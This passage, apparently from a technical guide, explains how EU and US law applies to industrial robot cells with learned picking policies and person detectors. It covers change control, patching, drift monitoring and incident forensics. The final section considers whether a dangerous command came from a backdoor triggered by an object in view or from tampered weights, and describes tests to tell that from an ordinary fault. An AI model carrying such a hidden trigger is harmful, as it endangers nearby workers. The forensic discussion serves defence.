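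Official guidance has not settled the matter. The notified bodies' sheets explain how much of a machine to assess but don't define the term. The Commission and an expert group are writing a guide to the regulation, and the group approved the chapter on corruption on 5 November 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the drafting group had not fully agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions as of October. The Commission's guide will not be binding. In a discussion about seat belts at the April meeting, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text regardless of the guide's interpretation.

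An integrator who needs an answer now can write to a notified body and the national authority before ordering the equipment. It is safer to plan for an outside assessment of any learned safety function than to rely on self-assessment. If the integrator self-assesses the cell and an authority later adopts the broad reading, the CE marking will lack the required notified body number, and the authority can restrict the cell's sale or order its withdrawal.

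### What changed in July 2026

Machinery with AI was also due to come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, whose main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. For AI in products, a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that falls under listed EU laws and has to undergo outside assessment. A learned person detector could therefore have needed to satisfy both laws.

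The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, takes machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. Only a few of the AI Act's articles still apply directly to machinery, including the one that defines high-risk systems. The Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

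Until machinery standards on AI exist, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show conformity with the AI requirements in Annex III. This may not help for some time, because those standards are also late and most of the requirements they would support are not yet in Annex III. The EU cites the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

The July regulation also narrows what counts as a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, performance, convenience or quality control no longer qualifies. Under the next paragraph, however, any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, so a vendor cannot avoid the definition just by calling a product "automation software".

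For a picking policy, the exception matters more than the rule, and the worst-command test is a sensible way to apply it. If the other safeguards protect the worker from anything the policy can command, a failure of the policy doesn't endanger her. If the integrator relies on the policy to hold parts firmly, as in the safety case with the partial screen, a failure might endanger her. The text doesn't specify whether to judge the failure with the other safeguards in place, but it would be hard to make sense of otherwise, because almost any program that moves a heavy arm would be dangerous without them.

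The Machinery Regulation defines "safety component" differently, as a physical or digital part that its maker sells separately to carry out a safety function and that the machine doesn't need in order to work. The picking policy doesn't meet this definition, because the cell can't pick without it. Neither does a person detector that an integrator develops for one cell and never sells separately, although it would be a safety component under the AI Act. A supplier's claim that its software "is not a safety component" is therefore unclear unless the supplier specifies which law it means.

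### Simplification or a gap

The change is mainly meant to avoid duplication. The legislators expected the two laws to overlap and wanted one set of rules suited to machinery. About 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, and a second assessment would be a serious burden for many of them. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should no longer have to assess an AI component under one law and then the complete machine under another. The commentary *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped.

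EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, is more cautious. It accepts that the aim is to reorganise the duties, but says their effectiveness will depend on what the Commission writes.

Learned safety functions will run for about 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028, without the detailed AI requirements. Moving machinery out of the AI Act did not cause this gap, because the regulation that moved it also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other products to August 2028. The general requirements of Annex III still apply in the meantime, so a manufacturer can't use the unfinished AI rules to justify selling a detector that misses people.

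The gap could open if the Commission is late. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to its text and can extend that to four, so the Commission has to finish by about the beginning of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. After August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply to other products but not directly to machinery, so machinery will be left without either set of requirements if the new parts of Annex III aren't ready.

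Some duties may also be dropped in the move. The list that the Commission has to reflect leaves out the AI Act's article on deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. That article requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. The Machinery Regulation covers how machines are designed and built, so it is poorly suited to such a duty, and national workplace law would have to impose it instead.

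The competence of the assessors raises a similar problem. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advised that assessors of self-evolving systems must meet some of the AI Act's conditions for notified bodies, but this advice relied on a provision of the Act that no longer covers machinery. The Machinery Regulation still requires assessors to have suitable knowledge of its Annex III, but the Commission's task is to add requirements for products, not assessors. Until the advice is updated, a manufacturer should ask a notified body what experience it has with neural networks.

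### Three cells under EU law

The answers below apply to a cell handed over after 20 January 2027. The second cell has two rows because the law sets different rules for a detector sold separately and one that the integrator builds into the cell.

| Cell | Narrow reading of "self-evolving" | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned picking policy behind conventional safeguards | The integrator assesses the cell | The same |
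| Frozen person detector, bought as a separate product | Part B: the detector's maker needs a notified body until harmonised standards cover it fully | Part A: the detector's maker always needs a notified body |
| Frozen person detector, built by the integrator for the cell | Probably not listed: the integrator assesses it | Part A: the integrator needs a notified body for the detector |
| Person detector that keeps learning in use | Part A: a notified body assesses the detector | The same |

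**The picking policy.** The policy in the example cell doesn't carry out a safety function, so Part A doesn't apply even if the policy counts as self-evolving. The AI Act's high-risk category doesn't apply either, because the cell needs no outside assessment. The partial screen is the weak point, because an authority could argue that the integrator has made the policy's grip a protective measure by including its slip rate in the safety case. The integrator could contest this, which might take months, or fit a full screen.

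Under the broad reading, the extra rules in point 1.2.1 would still apply to this cell. The integrator would have to document the policy's task and movement space and show that somebody can correct the machine at any time. Documenting both is useful whichever reading is right.

**The frozen detector.** If the integrator replaces the laser scanner with a camera and a trained network bought as a finished safety component, the dispute makes little practical difference for now. No harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation covers AI yet, so the maker needs a notified body even under Part B. The dispute will matter once a suitable standard exists, because only Part B would let the maker assess the detector without a notified body.

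The dispute matters most when the integrator develops the detector. Part B's entry for person detectors appears to cover only devices sold separately, while Part A expressly includes self-evolving systems built into a machine. An integrator could therefore, on the narrow reading, install its own frozen detector without outside assessment, while a specialist company selling the same network would need one. This perverse result is a good argument for the broad reading. The narrow reading would probably also keep the integrator's detector out of the AI Act's high-risk category, because the cell would need no outside assessment.

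Whoever assesses the detector would want evidence that it meets the limit of one missed entry in 25 million.

The detector that keeps learning falls in Part A under both readings and is also a high-risk system under the AI Act. The bigger obstacle is point 1.2.1, which prohibits changes to settings or rules that the machine generates, including while it is learning, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer would have to show that nothing the detector learns could make it miss more people.

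Approving the cell is difficult because the detector may train on its own errors. If it overlooks a worker in a dark jacket and stores the image as an empty floor, the next round of learning makes it more likely to overlook her again. A notified body that examined a specimen in March would know little about the detector running in June. The guidance in TR 5469 allows continued learning only where the AI can't affect the safety function.

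The manufacturer can avoid most of this by letting one copy of the detector learn without any control over the arm, while a frozen copy makes the decisions. Engineers can then test the learning copy and decide whether to freeze and install it. Someone still has to assess each replacement as a change to the cell.

### The United States

American law puts the main duty for safety on the employer, and no federal agency approves an industrial robot before its sale or first use. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the Act, along with more specific rules on guarding machines and disconnecting their power during maintenance, but it has no standard specifically for robots. Its inspectors usually see a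 cell only after it has started work, often because of an accident or a complaint.

The relevant industry standard is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American adoption of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. It is voluntary, but if a worker gets hurt, OSHA can use it as evidence that the industry recognised the hazard and knew a practical way to reduce it. An employer who followed the standard and kept the risk assessment has a much better defence. Many buyers also write the standard into their purchase contracts, which makes it binding on the integrator.

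All three cells would follow the same legal route in the United States. Nobody has to decide whether a detector is self-evolving, and an employer needs no one's permission to install one that keeps learning. But the employer then has to show, possibly after an injury, that the detector protected people adequately, and most of the evidence belongs to the vendor. The purchase contract should therefore give the employer access to the test records, the list of operating conditions and the model version history before the cell starts work.

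## Changing the software or the model after approval

The declaration of conformity describes the example cell as the integrator handed it over, but the software will soon change. Safety engineers prefer to leave validated software unchanged, because any change could invalidate the tests. Security engineers want to install fixes within days, because attackers can also learn about the vulnerabilities from the announcements. The model's vendor also retrains the policy to improve it.

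Sjoerd van der Zwaan of Solid Sands argues that new EU laws end the practice of freezing a machine's software and build tools after a single assessment. Even an unchanged program can behave differently after an update to the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Van der Zwaan recommends automated tests, which Solid Sands sells, after every compiler update. The argument is sound for devices on a network, but outsiders can exploit few flaws in a safety controller that accepts nothing from the network, so it can stay frozen for years. The integrator can therefore let the policy change often, the motion controller occasionally and the safety controller hardly ever.

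### When a change is a substantial modification

Most changes do not require a new conformity assessment under the Machinery Regulation. The European Union defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change, made after the machine is sold or put into service, that meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
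- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

If the employer replaces the gripper with a spinning cutter that the integrator never planned for, the change is a substantial modification because the cutter needs an interlocked guard connected to the safety controller. Retraining the policy so that it swings the arm faster near the opening, but within the speed cap, is not a substantial modification because the existing safeguards already allow for that speed.

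The definition gives odd results in some cases. If a fixed mesh panel is enough to contain a new hazard, the safety control system doesn't change, so the modification isn't substantial. Shrinking the scanner's zone could be far more dangerous, but on a literal reading it isn't a substantial modification either, because the remedy is to restore the zone rather than add a device. The employer would still be answerable under workplace law. An employer can't escape the definition by leaving out a necessary guard, because the definition depends on what the change requires.

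The integrator can plan for retraining in the original risk assessment by stating what the vendor may change, what must stay the same and which tests each new model has to pass. A statement that the policy may change at any time would probably not satisfy an authority, because it contains nothing that anyone could assess. *Transformation of machinery* (2024), from the Dutch industry association FME, offers a flowchart for sorting changes, with separate guidance on repairs, substantial modifications and digital modifications.

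Whoever carries out a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer and has to assess the machine and sign a new declaration. If the change affects the safety of only one machine in an assembly, these duties cover only that machine. An importer or distributor becomes the manufacturer after making any change that might affect compliance, even if it is not substantial. If the vendor sends a model and the employer's technician installs it, it is unclear which of them carried out the modification. The vendor and the employer should settle this in their contract in advance, although an authority may disagree with what they agreed.

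The new manufacturer will need the vendor's records. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the original provider of a high-risk AI system must now share the technical documentation and known failure modes with a company that takes over its role, and give that company access for testing. That duty doesn't apply directly to machinery, so the integrator should write it into the contract.

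### Sorting changes before installation

Many changes that are not substantial modifications still need testing. Before anyone installs a change, the integrator should check whether it affects a safety function, the worst command the arm can carry out, or a claim in the safety case.

| Change | What to retest | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch outside the safety controller | A trial run and the network settings; also stopping time and distance if the patch affects the motion controller | The employer's responsible engineer, using the maker's list of tests |
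| Patch inside the safety controller | Every safety function from sensor to brake, including reaction times, simulated faults and restart | The maker for the controller's PL, the integrator for the cell |
| New limit settings | The separation or contact calculation, measured stops, the edge of the scanner's zone | The integrator, after a second person has checked the values |
| Retrained weights | Every claim the safety case makes about the policy | The vendor for the release, the integrator for its use in this cell |
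| New task or tool | The whole risk assessment, then every safeguard it affects | The integrator, or whoever becomes the manufacturer |

A patch outside the safety controller can still make a safety function inadequate. Suppose an update to the motion controller increases the stopping time of an arm moving at 1.0 m/s from 0.30 to 0.35 s. The worker can walk another 80 mm before the arm stops, and the arm travels another 25 mm. The separation distance must therefore increase from 1.15 m to about 1.26 m, even though the scanner and the safety controller are unchanged.

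### Why a retrained model needs its own evidence

According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), under the European Commission's guidance on that law, which covers the security of digital products, manufacturers need not repeat tests for aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. Engineers who patch a conventional program can usually identify these aspects by tracing which functions use the changed lines. Vendors can rarely identify them in a neural network. Retraining can alter millions of weights at once, so no part of the policy's behaviour is clearly unaffected.

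A lower failure rate can also hide a new danger. Suppose the old model failed at four picks in 100 and the new one fails at three. The new model may have learned to separate tangled parts but also started gripping oily ones by a corner, so that it throws parts more often.

With the partial screen, the example cell's safety case requires 36,000 carries without a slip, which takes 120 hours of testing. The cell works about 333 hours a month, so testing after each monthly retraining would take more than a third of that time. Ten cells could share the test at 12 hours each, but only if their parts and conditions match. A full screen is probably cheaper, because the safety case would no longer need a limit on slips.

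Regression tests repeat a fixed set of cases after each change to check that nothing has become worse. For the example cell, the set might include nearly empty bins, oily parts and every arrangement that caused a slip in production. Testers can run the old and new models on the same arrangements and look at the trials in which only one failed. If the new model failed in nine of ten such trials, luck is an unlikely explanation, because two equally good models would produce a result at least that bad for the new one only about 1% of the time. The vendor must not train on these cases, or the test will no longer show how the model handles cases it hasn't seen.

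Replaying stored camera images is quicker, but it shows only what the new model would command at each recorded moment. If the new model would have moved the arm differently, the later images don't show what the camera would have seen.

A silent trial has the same limit. The new model receives live images and the software records its commands while the old model still drives the arm. The trial can reveal crashes, slow responses and large disagreements between the models, but it cannot show whether the new model's grip would have held.

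Silent trials are more useful for a person detector, because a worker's entry into the zone doesn't depend on the new detector's output. The integrator can compare the new detector's output with the scanner's and examine every entry the detector missed. However, workers enter the cell's zone only about 100,000 times a year, so collecting the 75 million entries needed for PL d would take about 750 years.

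In a staged release, the vendor installs the model in one cell, then in a few more, and finally in all of them. At 300 carries an hour, a fault that causes one slip in 1,000 carries has a 91% chance of appearing in the first eight-hour shift, while a fault that causes one slip in 100,000 has a 2.4% chance. The first cell should have a full screen, so that its worker's safety doesn't depend on the claim under test.

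If the new model performs badly, staff can roll back to the previous one. They should stop the arm first and also restore the matching camera calibration and settings. Rollback conflicts with the security rule against reinstalling old software with known flaws. The integrator can resolve this by allowing the old weights but not the old software, provided someone has already tested those weights with the patched software.

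### A critical flaw announced during production

Suppose the plant learns that the example cell's arm has the Dashboard Server flaw described earlier, CVE-2026-8153, which lets anyone who can reach the server run commands on the robot's operating system. The plant's production software uses the server to restart the arm after ordinary faults, so switching the server off will cause some disruption.

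Universal Robots advises customers to update as soon as possible. For those who can't, it suggests isolating the robot from business networks, disabling the server if the application doesn't use it, and restricting access to trusted computers. The times and costs below are assumptions for the example cell.

| Response | Time | Remaining risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the cell | Minutes | Malware already inside, USB sticks, laptops | No remote maintenance, production data or new models |
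| Disable the server | Minutes | Flaws in other services | Staff have to restart the arm at the pendant |
| Restrict access to one computer | Minutes | An attacker who controls that computer | Very little |
| Patch and revalidate | Four hours | Flaws nobody has found yet | About 1,200 parts |

The integrator should isolate the cell and disable the server on Tuesday, then patch at the first planned stop, perhaps on Saturday. Patching immediately, without tests, could lengthen the robot's stopping distance without anyone noticing. Waiting for the annual shutdown would leave the plant relying on isolation for months, and someone would eventually reconnect the cable.

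The Machinery Regulation requires that losing a network connection must not create a hazard, such as an unexpected start or a dropped part. Staff should still stop the arm before they disconnect the cell, rather than rely on that protection in an emergency. Before patching, they should copy the logs and compare the robot's programs and settings with clean copies, because an update can overwrite traces of an intruder. If they find an unexplained change, or the maker can't rule out that an attacker could alter the safety settings, the cell should stay stopped.

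The patch comes as a new version of the robot's software, so an arm several versions behind may receive many other changes too. After installing it, the integrator measures the worst-case stop, checks that the payload and network settings are unchanged, and runs the regression tests with the current policy. The cell can then go back on the network. The patch isn't a substantial modification, provided it creates no new hazard and needs no new safeguard.

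### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, which can include robot arms, safety controllers and separately sold software. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act doesn't cover software that runs only on a remote server, unless that software supports the functions of a covered product. An integrator that combines bought-in components into a cell and supplies it under its own name also counts as a manufacturer.

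Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as announced in the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. An early warning is due within 24 hours of learning of the event, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, and the final report on a severe incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

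Manufacturers don't have to report a serious flaw until there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it. The Dashboard Server flaw would not have been reportable on the evidence in the May advisory. The duty covers robots sold years ago, even those the maker no longer supports. The reporting period starts when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer reasonable certainty that the flaw has been exploited. The reporting platform doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026), so manufacturers need their own record.

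The main duties, including secure design, conformity assessment and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. That date still stands. A correction listed in the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026) affects only the German text. In September, legislators were still considering a proposal to combine the reporting channels of several EU laws, but it would not change the deadlines.

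The Machinery Regulation's rules on protection against corruption take effect almost 11 months before the CRA's obligations. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, manufacturers' associations sought a later start to align the two dates and put the cost of compliance at more than €1 million per platform architecture. European trade unions objected that companies that were still unprepared would not prepare if given more time. No delay is expected, so an integrator handing over a cell in spring 2027 must protect it against tampering before the CRA obliges the arm's maker to supply security updates, and the purchase contract should cover that period.

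Robot arms often work for ten to twenty years, but the CRA's minimum support period is five. The period must reflect how long users can expect to use the product, so five years is not meant as the default. However, manufacturers may also consider how long competitors support similar products and how long suppliers support the core components, according to the Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. If a maker settles on five years for an arm bought in 2028 and used until 2043, the employer has no guaranteed fixes for the last ten years. The maker must state at the time of purchase when support will end, so the buyer can compare arms and plan to isolate or replace the controller.

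Only the Act's reporting duty applies to robot arms placed on the market before 11 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them later. Even then, Orrick explains, the whole product doesn't have to comply with the Act. Owners of most robots now in factories will therefore never have a legal right to security updates.

The CRA can also make it harder to keep using a validated version. When a software maker releases a substantially modified version, the CRA lets it provide security fixes only for that version, if users of older ones can upgrade for free and without paying to adapt their hardware or software environment. It is unclear whether revalidating a robot cell counts as such a cost. An employer who has skipped upgrades to keep an approved cell unchanged may find that the only available fix is in a version nobody has tested on that cell.

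Under the CRA's own definition, an unplanned change is a substantial modification if it may affect compliance with the security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. If the vendor adds voice commands through a cloud service, the larger attack surface could make the change substantial under the CRA, even if the cell needs no new safeguard under the Machinery Regulation. A heavier gripper that requires stronger floor anchors could be substantial under the Machinery Regulation but not under the CRA. A security patch that only reduces risk normally isn't substantial under either law.

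### Monitoring the cell in use

Injuries are too rare to show whether a cell is becoming more dangerous, so staff need to count events that happen more often. Useful ones include supervisor overrides, protective stops caused by the policy, and near misses, such as a part hitting the screen or the arm stopping closer to the worker than planned.

The safety case allows one slip in 12,000 carries. The arm makes 24,000 carries in an 80-hour week, so a policy exactly at the limit would average two slips a week. It would produce six or more in only about one week in 60. Six slips in a week are therefore strong evidence that the policy's slip rate is above the limit, but staff should examine each slip as it occurs.

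A sudden drop in the number of events can also be a warning. If the scanner normally stops the arm 200 times a shift but now stops it five times, while the worker is loading just as many trays, somebody may have bypassed the scanner.

Drift is a gradual change in the policy's input, for example because a lens gets dirty or a supplier uses more oil. Staff should compare current images with those from the acceptance tests, not with last week's. If the images get 1% darker every week, no weekly comparison looks alarming, but after a year they are about 41% darker. The same applies to part weights and grip widths. Even drift that looks harmless is a good reason to repeat some regression tests, since the policy may be sensitive to changes that people barely notice.

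The change log should record the versions of the weights, software and settings, as well as repairs and new batches of parts. All devices need synchronised clocks. If the industrial PC's clock is two minutes off, an investigator comparing its log with the safety controller's could examine a pick ten cycles too early or too late.

### Telling a fault from an attack

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not apply the emergency brake. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The same problem would arise in the example cell if a part flew past the screen and the staff just restarted the arm.

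After an incident, staff should first rescue people and make the cell safe. They should then disconnect the network and, if it is safe, leave the industrial PC switched on, because cutting its power erases the copy of the weights in its memory. Investigators save that copy and the logs, then compare the weights, programs and settings with the approved versions. They should not rely on the pendant's screen for this comparison.

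They can also feed the recorded observations into a clean copy of the policy on another computer. Some policies, such as diffusion policies, start from random noise, so the cell has to log the random values too. Otherwise the clean copy may give a different command even if the cell's policy hasn't been altered.

| Finding | Possible attack | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| A setting has changed without a log entry | An intruder changed it and deleted the entry | A technician's change was never logged |
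| The clean copy gives a different command | Someone altered the weights in memory or the message to the arm | A memory error or a different software version |
| The clean copy gives the same dangerous command | A backdoor or a misleading object in view | An ordinary error by the model |
| Several cells fail on the same day | A malicious update | A bad update or an unusual batch of parts |

If the clean copy repeats the dangerous command, investigators can remove objects from the recorded image one at a time. If the command becomes normal when a blue cup disappears, the cup probably triggered the dangerous command. That doesn't prove an attack, because the policy may have learned an accidental connection from its demonstrations. The vendor's records of who made each demonstration could help determine whether there was an attack.

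Sometimes the evidence will fit both explanations. The manufacturer or the employer can still report the incident voluntarily under the CRA, which also accepts reports of near misses. Before restarting, staff should allow for both explanations by reloading every device from clean copies, replacing the passwords, and returning to an earlier model only if it doesn't give the same command on the recorded images. The integrator should also close the gap in the screen, because another part could come through it whether or not anyone planned the first one.
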